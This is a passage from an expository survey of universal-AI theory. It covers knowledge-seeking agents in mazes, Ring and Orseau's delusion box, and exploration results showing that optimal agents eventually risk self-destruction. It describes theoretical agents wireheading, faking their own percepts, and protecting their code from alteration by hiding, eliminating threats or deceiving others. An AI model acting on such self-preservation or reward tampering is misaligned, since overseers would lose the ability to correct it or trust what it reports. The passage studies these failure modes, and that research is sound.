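Orseau et al. included some toy experiments in the 2013 paper. In 2017, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter compared the Square, Shannon and KL agents in small mazes, and described their experiments as the first on variants of AIXI.

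The standard maze was a 10 × 10 grid of tiles. The agent started in the top left corner and could move in four directions or stand still. It observed only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls. One tile held a dispenser that gave 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step, and it looked like an empty tile until it gave points. The points were part of the percept, so they were evidence about the maze, but the knowledge-seeking agents did not value them. Aslanides and colleagues scored these agents by the share of the maze they explored and averaged the scores over 50 runs.

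Exact planning was impossible even at this size, so the agents used Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a plan by simulating random continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Each decision used 600 simulations that looked six steps ahead. Six steps is a very short horizon for the discount factor of 0.99 used in the tests, because those steps carry only about 6% of the total weight the agent gives to its future.

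The planner also needs to know the range of possible utilities. The Square agent's utility lies between −1 and 0. For the KL agent, Aslanides and colleagues used a range from zero to the entropy of a uniform prior, although zero is not a strict lower limit, since a single percept can raise the entropy, as the red flash did. The Shannon agent's utility has no upper limit, so they had to pick one arbitrarily. This choice could explain some of that agent's poor performance, though the Square agent, whose utility has known limits, had the same trouble with noise.

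The clearest test used a tile that produced random percepts. Aslanides and colleagues drew the percepts from a set so large that each one was less probable than anything the agent expected to meet by exploring. In Aslanides's 2016 thesis, the Square and Shannon agents got "hooked on noise" and stopped exploring, while the KL agent explored normally. The test was built to expose this weakness, so it is better evidence for the theory than for how often such a tile would matter. Neural-network agents rewarded for surprise have had the same problem.

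The other results depended heavily on what the agent was allowed to be unsure about. Aslanides and colleagues could not list every possible maze, because even a 6 × 6 grid whose tiles can each be open or walled has 2^36 versions, about 70 billion. They tried two substitutes.

In the location model, the agent knew everything about the maze except where the dispenser was. That makes 100 hypotheses and at most 6.6 bits to learn. At the start, stepping onto a new tile is worth about 0.06 bits by either measure, because the dispenser is probably somewhere else. The first payout reveals the dispenser's exact location. From then on the dispenser is the only source of chance in the maze, with an entropy of 0.81 bits per step, and the Square and Shannon agents stayed beside it. The KL agent had nothing left to learn, so all its actions had equal value and it chose among them at random. It explored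 slightly more of the maze than the others, but after the first payout the extra exploration came from this random tie-breaking.

Aslanides found that on average the two entropy-seeking agents collected more points in this model than the agent that was trying to collect points, and had no good hypothesis for why. Staying at a random dispenser is a good way to collect points from it, which explains why the entropy-seeking agents did well but not why the reward-seeking agent did worse.

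In the tile model, the agent was unsure about each tile separately, including whether it was a wall, whether it was a dispenser and how often it gave a reward. All three agents explored more because there was more to find out, and the KL agent now explored far more than the other two. In one run it came across the dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440. In a run shown in the thesis, an agent of the same kind had visited every reachable tile well before step 200. Single runs of a randomised planner can easily differ by that much, so neither figure shows its typical speed.

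The agent in the tile model was still gaining information at step 440, some of it from tiles it had already visited. It estimated each tile's probability of giving a reward separately, like the bias of an unknown coin, and every further visit makes such an estimate slightly more precise. In the location model, an agent with the same utility function in the same maze had nothing left to learn once the dispenser gave a reward. The reward-seeking agent also explored for longer with the tile model, continuing after it had found a dispenser because it still thought there might be a better one. So the designer's choice of model class, as well as the prior, influences what the agent investigates.

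## Whether an agent can fake its own knowledge: the delusion box

An agent that controls its own inputs might get a high score without exploring a maze, by feeding itself percepts that score well. In 2011, Ring and Orseau used a thought experiment to ask which kinds of agent would do this. They concluded that agents seeking reward, goals or accurate prediction all have reason to deceive themselves, and that only the knowledge-seeking agent would keep its attention on the real world.

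Researchers call this kind of shortcut "wireheading", after rats that neglected food to stimulate electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as interfering with how reward is computed or observed. According to the online entry *Delusion Box*, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau extended the question to agents that have no reward channel.

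### The box and the split action

Ring and Orseau divide the agent's world into an inner environment and a delusion box. Percepts from the inner environment pass through the box before they reach the agent. Each action has two parts: an ordinary action on the inner environment, and a program d that the box runs on the percept:

percept received = d(percept sent)

At first, d leaves every percept unchanged. The agent can replace d at any step, for example with a program that alters a single number in the percept, or with a program that discards the percept and outputs a fixed picture. The inner environment has no access to this program.

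The agent does not know at the start that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough that P(box), the probability it assigns to a box existing, is high enough for their argument to hold. The box stands for any such shortcut, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers reward. Ring and Orseau think an intelligent agent in the real world is likely to find one.

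### Three agents that use the box

The reward-seeking agent's utility is the reward it receives, a number between 0 and 1. It can program the box to replace that number with 1 and leave the rest of each percept alone. This plan earns 1 per step if there is a box, so it is worth at least P(box). If the agent leaves the box alone, it expects an average reward of r̄ in worlds with a box, and Ring and Orseau generously allow it the maximum of 1 in worlds without one. Leaving the box alone is then worth at most P(box) · r̄ + 1 − P(box), so the agent uses the box at the latest when

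P(box) > 1/(2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. An agent that already earns 0.9 might not use the box until P(box) reaches 0.91. Both figures are upper limits. If the agent also expected a reward of 0.5 in worlds without a box, it would use the box by the time P(box) passed one half.

This agent has no false beliefs. It knows where the 1s come from, but its utility depends only on the number it receives. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and still receives information about the world.

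The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 the first time its percepts show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose the goal is to see a signal that a parcel has arrived. Delivering the parcel takes five steps, while the box can display the signal after one. Delivery therefore has a value of 1/32 and using the box has a value of P(box)/2, so the agent fakes the signal if P(box) exceeds 1/16.

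The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 for every percept it predicts correctly. It has to make some errors to learn anything, since each error rules out environments that predicted something else. Together, the environments with a box have more weight than the true environment alone, so Ring and Orseau argue that the agent needs fewer errors to learn that it has a box than to learn how its world works. Once more than half of the remaining weight is on environments with a box, the agent programs the box to output something predictable, such as endless zeros. It has to block every real percept, because any it let through might cause another error.

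### Why the knowledge-seeker does not rely on it

Orseau's first knowledge-seeking agent gains utility by discarding environments. If it uses the delusion box to show itself a picture, it can discard the environments without a box, where the picture would not have appeared, but it can't discard any environment with a working box, because they would all have produced the same picture. To learn which of these is the true environment, the agent has to let percepts from the inner environment through.

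For example, suppose there are eight possible inner worlds, each with or without a working box, and all 16 combinations are equally likely to the agent. There is in fact a box, but one look at the inner world shows only which of the eight it is.

| Plan for two steps | Environments left | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Print a test picture twice | 8 of 16 | −0.5 |
| Look at the inner world twice | 2 of 16 | −0.125 |
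| Print once and look once | 1 of 16 | −0.0625 |

In the best plan, the agent uses the box once, as an experiment. This fits Ring and Orseau's statement, since they say only that the agent will not use the box "consistently".

Their statement concerns the optimal agent, which already knows which environment is true. They expect the learning agent to behave similarly but do not prove it. Orseau's convergence result supports this expectation by showing that the learner's value approaches the optimal value in deterministic computable worlds. But when the agent has almost nothing left to learn from the inner world, printing zeros barely lowers its value, so a nearly optimal agent might still do it.

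Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems with proofs. In a direct reply, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard also points out that the arguments are incomplete as proofs despite their formal style.

### What an agent can learn from its own insertions

In the 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau explained this resistance by saying that the agent already knows what it would insert. Information theory makes this more exact with the data-processing inequality, under which no function of an observation carries more information about the world than the observation itself.

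Let W be the environment, O the percept that the inner environment sends, and Z = d(O) the percept that the box delivers. The mutual information I(W; O) is the number of bits that O is expected to reveal about W. One can count what O and Z reveal together in either order, where the vertical bar means "given":

I(W; O, Z) = I(W; O) + I(W; Z | O)

I(W; O, Z) = I(W; Z) + I(W; O | Z)

The last term of the first line is zero because O and the program determine Z, and the last term of the second line cannot be negative, so I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; O). The same holds if the program adds random noise, as long as the noise is independent of W. The information-seeking agent's expected gain is I(W; Z), so no program in the box can raise it above I(W; O).

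The perfect dial from the previous section, which points left in environment A and right in environment B, shows what different programs do.

| Program in the box | Entropy of the percept | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the reading alone | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Swap left and right | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Always show "left" | 0 | 0 |
| Flip the reading one time in four | 1 bit | 0.189 bits |
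| Show a throw of an eight-sided die | 3 bits | 0 |

No such inequality prevents a delusion box from increasing reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models the box as a function applied to the reward alone. For example, a sensor tampered with so that it always reports 1 doubles the utility of an agent that would otherwise receive 0.5.

The last row of the table shows how noise can act as a delusion for Orseau's first agent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) therefore states that a knowledge-seeking agent's resistance to the delusion box depends on whether the box's programs can generate percepts at random.

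The inequality also assumes that the agent knows how the box works. Before the first test, the percept the agent receives depends on the unknown box as well as on O, so the agent can learn something from it that it could not learn from O. This is real learning, because the box is part of the world.

Another assumption is that the agent can work out what its own program will print. Ring and Orseau's agents can do this because they have unlimited computing power. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) notes that AIXI would not need calculators or scratchpads for the same reason. A real agent does need such tools. It could program the box to print the factors of a number it cannot factor itself, and it would learn something true, but nothing about the inner environment. It could also have the box run a scrambling program whose output it cannot predict. That output would look like noise to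 the agent, even though the agent chose the program.

Finally, the inequality allows ties. Once the agent has read the dial, it is indifferent to whether it uses the box.

### Other utilities that are hard to fake

Orseau told Muehlhauser that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function that cannot be faked, adding that he was "not 100% sure". Hibbard had already proposed another candidate in his reply to Ring and Orseau, in which the agent infers a model of its environment from its history and then computes its utility from that model instead of from its percepts.

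Hibbard gives the example of a person who cares about some dogs and is content because they believe the dogs are resting in the kitchen, even without perceiving them. Watching a film about happy dogs would not change this belief, because the person knows that the film is fiction. Likewise, an agent that programs its box to show happy dogs knows that the picture came from the box, so its model of the real dogs and its utility stay the same. This is essentially Orseau's explanation applied to something other than knowledge.

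The difficulty is that the designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests describing things such as particular people or buildings and having the agent look for matching structures in its model. The search may find nothing, and Hibbard concedes that the method cannot work in arbitrary environments. The paper gives two examples but no general proof that such agents avoid self-delusion.

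A knowledge-seeker needs no such descriptions, because its utility depends on the weights of the environments, whatever they contain. That makes it simpler to define but less useful to a designer with another purpose. Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objected that its utility and horizon functions are very specialised, and wanted a method that would also protect agents built for other tasks.

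### When the environment can rewrite the agent

In the first stage of the thought experiment, the agent risks nothing by using the box. In the second, Ring and Orseau put the agent's code inside the inner environment, where both the agent and the environment can change it. An infinitely fast machine outside the environment still runs the code. Each action now has a third part, which proposes a new version of the agent, and each percept includes the code that will run next.

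For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step in which its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. Exploring helps this agent find dangers, but the agent can stop too early. In one example, a certain action deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this effect likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it would not notice if the action later became harmless.

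The reward-seeker comes to behave like the survival agent. With the box, it can get a reward of 1 at every step, as long as its code is intact and keeps programming the box. If its reward is 1 exactly when its code is unchanged, it has the same utility as the survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue this for an optimal agent in a simplified case, where the only possible change to its code turns it into a "simpleton" that makes the box output 0 forever. The agent can alter only the reward and leave its other percepts unchanged, so it still sees threats coming.

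The prediction-seeker also needs to survive, but it scores by replacing its percepts with predictable ones. To avoid danger it has to look at the world, which causes prediction errors. The goal-seeker's behavior depends on its goal. It may first find a safe place to use the box, which could involve hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It may also pursue its goal without the box, unless that is more dangerous.

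The knowledge-seeker does not reduce to a survival agent, because although it needs intact code to choose good experiments, keeping its code intact does not by itself teach it anything. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a related agent that scores 1 whenever a percept differs from its prediction, so the argument applies only indirectly to the agent they want to describe.

Suppose a shelter is perfectly safe but contains nothing to learn, while outside there are 5 bits to learn and a 10% chance that something overwrites the agent before it learns any of them. The survival agent stays in the shelter, but the information-seeking agent leaves because it expects to learn 4.5 bits outside. If it could first spend one step removing the threat, it would expect the full 5 bits one step later, and it would do so unless the delay reduced their value by more than a tenth. So this agent also protects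 itself, as a means of learning. Its utility function doesn't restrict how it does this or whom it deceives in the process.

An agent has this motive to guard its code only if it takes into account that the code might change. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, distinguish two ways to value a policy. An agent can assume that it will follow the policy forever, or it can allow for the environment altering the policy later. Ring and Orseau's formula allows for alteration because it computes future actions from whatever code the environment returns. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, warn that an agent may take very large risks if it does not recognise that something might alter its hardware or memory.

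### Forged memories and altered beliefs

An agent that programs the box and then loses its record of doing so will treat the printed picture as evidence about the inner environment. Orseau's explanation therefore depends on the agent remembering that it programmed the box. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring examine what happens if the environment can rewrite the agent's stored history but not its code.

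An agent can sometimes detect that its record has been forged, because the record may contain an action it would never have taken. But an environment can avoid this, for example by letting the agent run for ten steps, erasing the last five, changing the last remaining observation, and repeating the process. Every action on record is still one the agent would have chosen, so the environment can erase half of the agent's steps without leaving any sign.

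A trustworthy clock would reveal the missing steps, so the environment would have to forge histories of the right length, including the actions the agent would have taken. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can do this without limit to prediction-seekers and reward-seekers, because in some worlds their behaviour becomes predictable, but only a finite number of times to a knowledge-seeker. If the knowledge-seeker's next action were always predictable, two worlds could differ only in how they respond to an action it never takes. It would never tell them apart, which they say contradicts Orseau's convergence proof.

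Orseau and Ring acknowledge a gap in this argument. An environment might not need to predict the agent if it could transform a genuine history into a different but consistent one. Swapping every 0 and 1 would not work, because the agent's first action is always the same, but they do not rule out subtler transformations. The result is also about whether a forgery is detectable, and the agents in this part of their paper assume their memory is true without checking it. A finite number of forgeries can also be very large.

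The agent's score is also vulnerable to tampering, because an information-seeking agent on a real computer has to store its weights somewhere. Suppose it finds the blown fuse among four, a gain of 2 bits, then wipes its memory and repeats the tests. Its update rule will count another 2 bits, and the agent can do this as often as it likes. The data-processing inequality does not rule this out, because it limits what a percept can reveal, and wiping the memory changes the agent's beliefs without a percept.

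Whether the agent would choose to wipe its memory and repeat its tests depends on how it values the repeats. If it plans with its present beliefs, it already knows the results and expects to gain nothing. If its designers trained it to maximise the number that the update rule outputs, it benefits from wiping its memory. Orseau's first utility function would discourage this even if computed from the stored history, because an empty history brings back every discarded environment and utility falls to −1.

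*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested similar tampering on trained agents whose intrinsic reward was based on needs instead of information. The agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Besides the reward for the task, they earned reward for relieving three needs that grew over time: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. With this action available, 2 of 80 training runs solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

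Tampering was not the best strategy even by the agents' own reward. An agent could earn at most 0.75 per episode without solving the task, and in every layout Metoyer checked, some route to the goal earned more. The best policy would have used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal, but the agents failed to learn it. Subtracting 0.1 from their reward for each reset got them to solve the task again in every run. Ring and Orseau's argument is about optimal agents, and Metoyer's result is a reason not to assume that trained agents would behave the same way.

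### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI and the agents derived from it choose their actions from outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. Orseau and Ring's *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* went to the other extreme and treated the agent as a block of memory that the environment computes. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

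They study a smaller change: joint AIXI, an agent that uses a single mixture to predict both its actions and its percepts. One of their test worlds returns the agent's last action as its next percept. This world is in effect a delusion box that shows the agent whatever it chooses, so it bears directly on Orseau's claim that the agent already knows what it would insert.

Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as given and learns the rule of this world. Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's mixture can fail to learn that rule for some sequences of actions. After such a sequence, the agent could be unsure what it will see even though it chose the percept itself. Normalising the mixture fixes this, and the agent then learns to predict any deterministic computable world. The failure may never occur in practice, because it takes an adversary to pick the actions that cause it, and Wyeth and Hutter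 do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose them.

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treat their own actions as evidence about the world. An agent that chooses the box might infer, for example, that other agents like it will do the same. But it learns this from making the choice, before the box prints anything. Once the action is known, the data-processing inequality can be derived as before, and the printed percept adds no information.

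An agent that predicts its own actions can also learn that it may lose control of them. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth's alternative, self-reflective AIXI, can learn how it actually behaves there.

The disadvantage is that such an agent may not trust itself. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent that swims well wants to reach a nearby island but might not jump into the water, because it is not sure it will choose to swim once it is in. Wyeth offered a theorem about when a self-reflective agent would still act almost optimally, but has since marked it as broken. *Announcing AIXI Labs*, a July 2026 post introducing a new safety group, still listed as one of its open questions how best to model embedded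 agents that reason about themselves.

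## Exploring a world that can destroy the explorer

An information-seeking agent learns how its world works but doesn't use that knowledge to collect reward. AIXI does, but it can stop exploring too early. Several researchers have combined the two into agents that sometimes explore to gain knowledge and otherwise collect reward. In the long run, these agents act as well as possible in any computable world, which AIXI does not. To do this, they must keep trying things, including things that might destroy them.

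### Optimal from where the agent stands

Theorists judge these agents by asymptotic optimality, as they did Orseau's first agent, but with value measured in reward instead of knowledge. Let V*(h) be the highest value that any policy could have in the true environment after the history h, and V(h) the value of the agent's own policy. Both are scaled so that 1 stands for maximum reward at every future step. An agent is strongly or weakly optimal if it meets the matching condition in every computable environment:

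Strong: V*(h) − V(h) goes to zero with probability one

Weak: the average of V*(h) − V(h) over all steps so far goes to zero with probability one

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate the difference with two buttons that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Suppose an agent presses the worse button at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better one at all other steps. It presses the worse button only ten times in the first 1,000 steps, so its behaviour here satisfies the weak condition. It fails the strong one because, with a discount factor of 0.9, each bad press lowers value by at least 0.033, however late it comes. An agent that presses the worse button with probability 1/t at step t satisfies the strong condition, although it never permanently stops trying that button.

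Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments, so strong optimality across them requires randomness. But exploring at random with a probability that declines over time is not enough. Suppose the agent can discover something only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it will explore at only one of those steps on average, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

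Thompson sampling does better. The agent picks a hypothesis at random and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected gap between this agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero, although an occasional large gap is still possible at late steps.

V* and V are both measured from the agent's present history, so the standard doesn't count what the agent has already lost. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of an agent that destroys itself on the first step and receives a reward of 0 from then on, whatever it does. The gap between V* and V is then zero, so the agent counts as optimal.

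Without further assumptions, no agent could meet a standard that counted its first mistake. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, explain this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. If a second world swaps the two actions, then in at least one of the two worlds any agent has at most an even chance of getting the high reward.

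### BayesExp explores for a whole horizon

Lattimore's agent BayesExp switches between seeking information and maximising expected reward. At each decision, it calculates how much information it can expect to gain within its effective horizon, the number of steps that contain all but a fraction ε of its discount weight. If the expected gain exceeds ε, it follows the information-seeking policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise, it takes one step of the reward-maximising policy and checks again. The threshold ε shrinks towards zero over time.

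With a discount factor of 0.99, an exploration phase lasts 299 steps at a threshold of 0.05 and 459 steps at a threshold of 0.01. Lowering the threshold makes the phases longer, but they still take up a shrinking share of the agent's time. An agent whose prior has an entropy of 50 bits cannot expect to gain more than 50 bits in its life, so it cannot expect more than 50/0.05 = 1,000 phases that each have an expected gain of 0.05 bits. Those phases fill at most 299,000 steps, or 0.3% of the first hundred million.

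Leike and Hutter require the threshold to shrink slowly enough that the length of a phase, divided by the product of the agent's age and the threshold, goes to zero. Under that condition, they constructed a limit-computable version of BayesExp that is still weakly optimal. They proved this by showing that whenever the agent collects reward, it has little left to learn from any plan, so it predicts the results of all plans well and chooses a nearly optimal one. They also showed that the share of steps the agent spends exploring goes to zero.

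Discounting also matters, because no agent can be even weakly optimal if the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age or faster. Geometric discounting, which multiplies the weight by the same factor at each step, avoids this problem by keeping the horizon constant.

BayesExp cannot be strongly optimal because it is deterministic. Each time it begins an exploration phase, it commits to ignoring reward for nearly all of the future that counts toward its value. Its value can therefore drop sharply, and these drops may stay large even as they become rare.

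### Inq decides again at every step

Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, to remove those drops. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m. An m-step expedition is the plan that maximises expected information gain over m steps, including how to respond to each possible percept on the way. Inq also considers continuing expeditions that would have started k steps ago, for every k below m. It takes the action that such an expedition recommends with probability

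p(m, k) = min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η · expected gain }

where η is a constant that the designer sets and the expected gain is the one that the agent calculated for the start of the expedition. With the remaining probability it takes the action that maximises expected reward.

The first term in the minimum keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than one. It limits the probability of a one-step expedition to 1/2 and that of a two-step expedition to 1/12 for each possible starting point. Each length m has m starting points, so its limits add up to 1/(m(m+1)), and the limits for all lengths add up to one.

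Inq never commits to finishing an expedition. It draws again at every step, so the chance of choosing the same m-step expedition throughout is only p to the power m. Cohen and colleagues concede that this may look inefficient, but if an agent locked itself into long expeditions, its value would repeatedly plummet.

Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq is strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments. The proof assumes a prior with finite entropy. Suppose η is 1, the prior has 50 bits, and the probability of starting a two-step expedition is at least 0.01 at some step. The expected gain of the expedition is then at least 0.01 bits, and Inq completes it with probability at least 0.01², so it gains at least a millionth of a bit on average. Under Inq's prior, the expected number of such steps is at most 100 million, allowing for overlap between expeditions, because otherwise the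 expected total gain would exceed the 50 bits available.

The same reasoning works for any length and any probability above zero, so exploration fades. It fades only because Inq has little left to learn, even from the most informative plans. By then Inq, like the pure information-seeker, can also predict the results of plans it does not follow. It therefore finds a nearly optimal plan and almost always follows it.

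The proof needs an effective horizon that does not keep growing, because an agent that became ever more farsighted might never learn fast enough about the distant future. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent whose horizon keeps growing can be strongly optimal. They also note that no computable policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, though Inq is computable for many smaller classes of environments. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, lists the exact degree of Inq's uncomputability as an open problem and suggests that it may be higher than AIXI's.

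In mazes of 10 × 10 tiles with one reward dispenser, Inq performed about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling over 50 runs. In 20 × 20 mazes, it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues think the larger maze hurt Thompson sampling because the agent often picked a hypothesis in which the dispenser was too far away for its six-step planner to reach. It then moved at random, while the other two agents headed for unvisited tiles. The mazes contained nothing dangerous, so the experiment did not test whether Inq survives while exploring.

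### Why such an agent tries everything

Leike had already said informally that in a world with traps, an agent either gets caught in one or is not asymptotically optimal. In their 2020 paper, Cohen, Catt and Hutter turned this into a theorem about any event, though the case of interest is the agent's destruction.

They define an event as "accessible infinitely often" if the agent keeps getting recognisable chances to cause it. More exactly, some situation that a program can recognise must recur forever, and following some computable plan of fixed length from that situation must cause the event with at least a fixed probability above zero. Otherwise, the event has become inaccessible.

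The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the true environment makes the agent's value approach 1, which is called the "No Heaven" assumption. The agent may still get the maximum reward infinitely often, but it cannot forever keep getting nearly maximal reward for the bulk of its horizon. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability one every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

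To see why, suppose the agent passes a lever every day. It pulls the lever five times, gets nothing, and never pulls it again. A second world is identical except that the sixth pull brings maximum reward forever. This world is computable if the first one is, so a strongly optimal agent has to do well in it. The agent never makes the sixth pull, so its experience is the same in both worlds. But in the second world V* is 1 whenever the agent stands at the lever, while the value of the agent's own policy stays below 1 by some fixed margin. The gap does not go to zero, so the agent is not strongly optimal.

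It must therefore pull a sixth time, and by the same argument a seventh, an eighth, and so on without end. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma and extend it to plans of any length. If each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its probability of surviving is 37% after 100 pulls and 0.004% after 1,000, and it approaches zero as the pulls continue. One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether a person who jumped from high enough would fly, and being bothered that the question could never be settled.

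Under the theorem, the agent can avoid destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible to it. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that had lost every means of destroying itself would have lost many other abilities too. Even a pen gives a person some capacity for self-harm. The word would be odd for a chess program, which never had any means of destroying itself. The result holds however destruction is defined. For example, it could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that later percepts no longer depend on what the agent does.

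The version for weakly optimal agents covers only chances that come up regularly, meaning in a share of all steps that does not fall to zero. If the lever is available at one step in every hundred, a weakly optimal agent keeps pulling it. If it is available only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the weak theorem does not imply that the agent ever pulls it, because missing those chances hardly affects the average. This exception does not apply to BayesExp, Inq or Thompson sampling. According to Cohen and colleagues, all three satisfy the lemma whether or not a heaven is accessible.

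AIQI, a newer agent introduced by Kim and Lee (2026) in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, explores much more simply but has the same problem. It predicts its own future reward directly instead of modelling its environment. Kim and Lee proved that its value eventually stays within a chosen distance ε of the optimum if its predictor can represent the consequences of AIQI's own behaviour. AIQI takes random actions with a constant probability, which the theorem limits to ε(1 − γ)/10 for a discount factor γ. With ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, that is at most one random action per 10,000 steps on average. Because this rate never falls, AIQI repeats every finite sequence of actions infinitely often, so it too eventually causes any destruction that stays accessible. Kim and Lee suggest replacing the random actions with knowledge-seeking exploration, but the results for Inq give no reason to expect that this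 would make AIQI safer in the long run.

These results don't establish when an agent would run a fatal experiment. Inq explores less and less, so its fatal experiment could come arbitrarily late. The argument also assumes that the agent must perform well in every computable world. If a designer rules out worlds in which the sixth pull brings paradise, the agent need not pull the lever, though it would miss the paradise if it existed. In the discussion under the forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader argued that people know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow and so can skip most of this exploration. Cohen replied that people are only "pretty sure" of that, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

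Another reader asked why not simply use a Bayes-optimal agent such as AIXI, which can judge that an experiment is not worth the risk. Cohen answered that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior, so one can infer little from Bayes-optimality about how much an agent will explore or whether it will strike the right balance.

### Whether a pure knowledge-seeker meets the same end

As stated, the theorem does not cover an agent that seeks only knowledge. It applies to agents whose reward approaches the optimum, whereas a pure knowledge-seeker ignores a reward dispenser once it has nothing left to learn from it. The result of Orseau et al. implies that the information-seeking agent also avoids known traps, though it may still investigate a possible one.

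The lemma nevertheless seems to hold for the information-seeking agent too, though this is an inference from the agent's properties, not a theorem from the paper by Cohen, Catt and Hutter. Suppose the agent discounts geometrically and its prior has finite entropy and includes every computable environment. It can gain only a finite amount of information, so the value of its best plan must go to zero. But for any lever it has stopped pulling, there is a hypothesis that the next pull will produce something new. If the agent never makes that pull, no evidence counts against the hypothesis, and the expected gain from pulling stays above some fixed positive level. Eventually every other plan is worth less than that, so the agent pulls the lever.

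Suppose a door always stands one step away. The agent assigns a 99.9% probability to the door leading to a trap where it can learn nothing more, and 0.1% to it leading somewhere harmless. Opening the door would yield an expected 0.0114 bits of information. The agent leaves it alone while there are better things to investigate. However, with a prior of 50 bits and a discount factor of 0.99, the values of the agent's best plans can add up to at most 50/0.01 = 5,000 over its whole life. Each step before it opens the door adds at least 0.0114 to that total, so its expected wait is at most about 440,000 steps.

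The conclusion holds, though the numbers change, if the agent cannot learn anything from an experiment that destroys it. Counting only the case in which the door is harmless, the agent expects to gain 0.001 · 9.97 bits, or about 0.01 bits, and this amount also stays the same for as long as it waits.

So avoiding known traps does little to protect an agent that never becomes completely certain what a trap is. A smaller model class could give it that certainty. If every hypothesis in the class predicted that the door leads to a trap, the agent would expect to learn nothing by opening it, and would stay away while it had anything else to learn. Once it had learned everything, opening the door would have the same value as every other action, and an agent that breaks ties at random would eventually go through. The entropy-seeking agent may last longer because noise can distract it. If it finds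 a screen of static, the value of its best plan never falls, and it may never open the door.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen concludes in the forum post, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." The alternative is to let a person or some other trusted party explore. The 2020 paper compares this to parents keeping a child's surroundings safe enough that a mistake may break an arm but not a neck. It then describes an agent named Mentee, which never chooses an exploratory action itself.

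At each step Mentee either takes the action that maximises its expected reward or lets a mentor act for it. The mentor need not be an expert, but the designer must trust it not to do whatever the designer fears. Mentee has beliefs both about its environment and about the mentor's policy, and it counts information about either as a gain. The probability that it defers to the mentor is

Σ_m Σ_{k<m} 1/(m²(m+1)) · min{ 1, (η/m) · gain(m, k) }

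Here gain(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from letting the mentor act for m steps. The fractions are the same as Inq's limits and add up to one. If η is 0.1 and Mentee expects 2 bits per step at every length, it defers with probability 0.2. At 10 or more bits per step, it always defers.

Mentee calculates how much it could learn from watching the mentor, whereas Inq calculates how much it could learn from the most informative plan available, and may then carry out that plan. If the mentor never touches the lever, Mentee expects to learn nothing about it by deferring, and leaves unresolved what the lever does.

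Cohen and colleagues proved that Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, because there is a limited amount to learn from the mentor. They also proved that, in the limit, Mentee's value is at least as high as that of the mentor's policy. By then Mentee accurately predicts the results of the mentor's policy, so it would notice if its own policy earned less and would switch. Both proofs assume that Mentee's effective horizon is bounded, its priors have finite entropy, and its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's policy.

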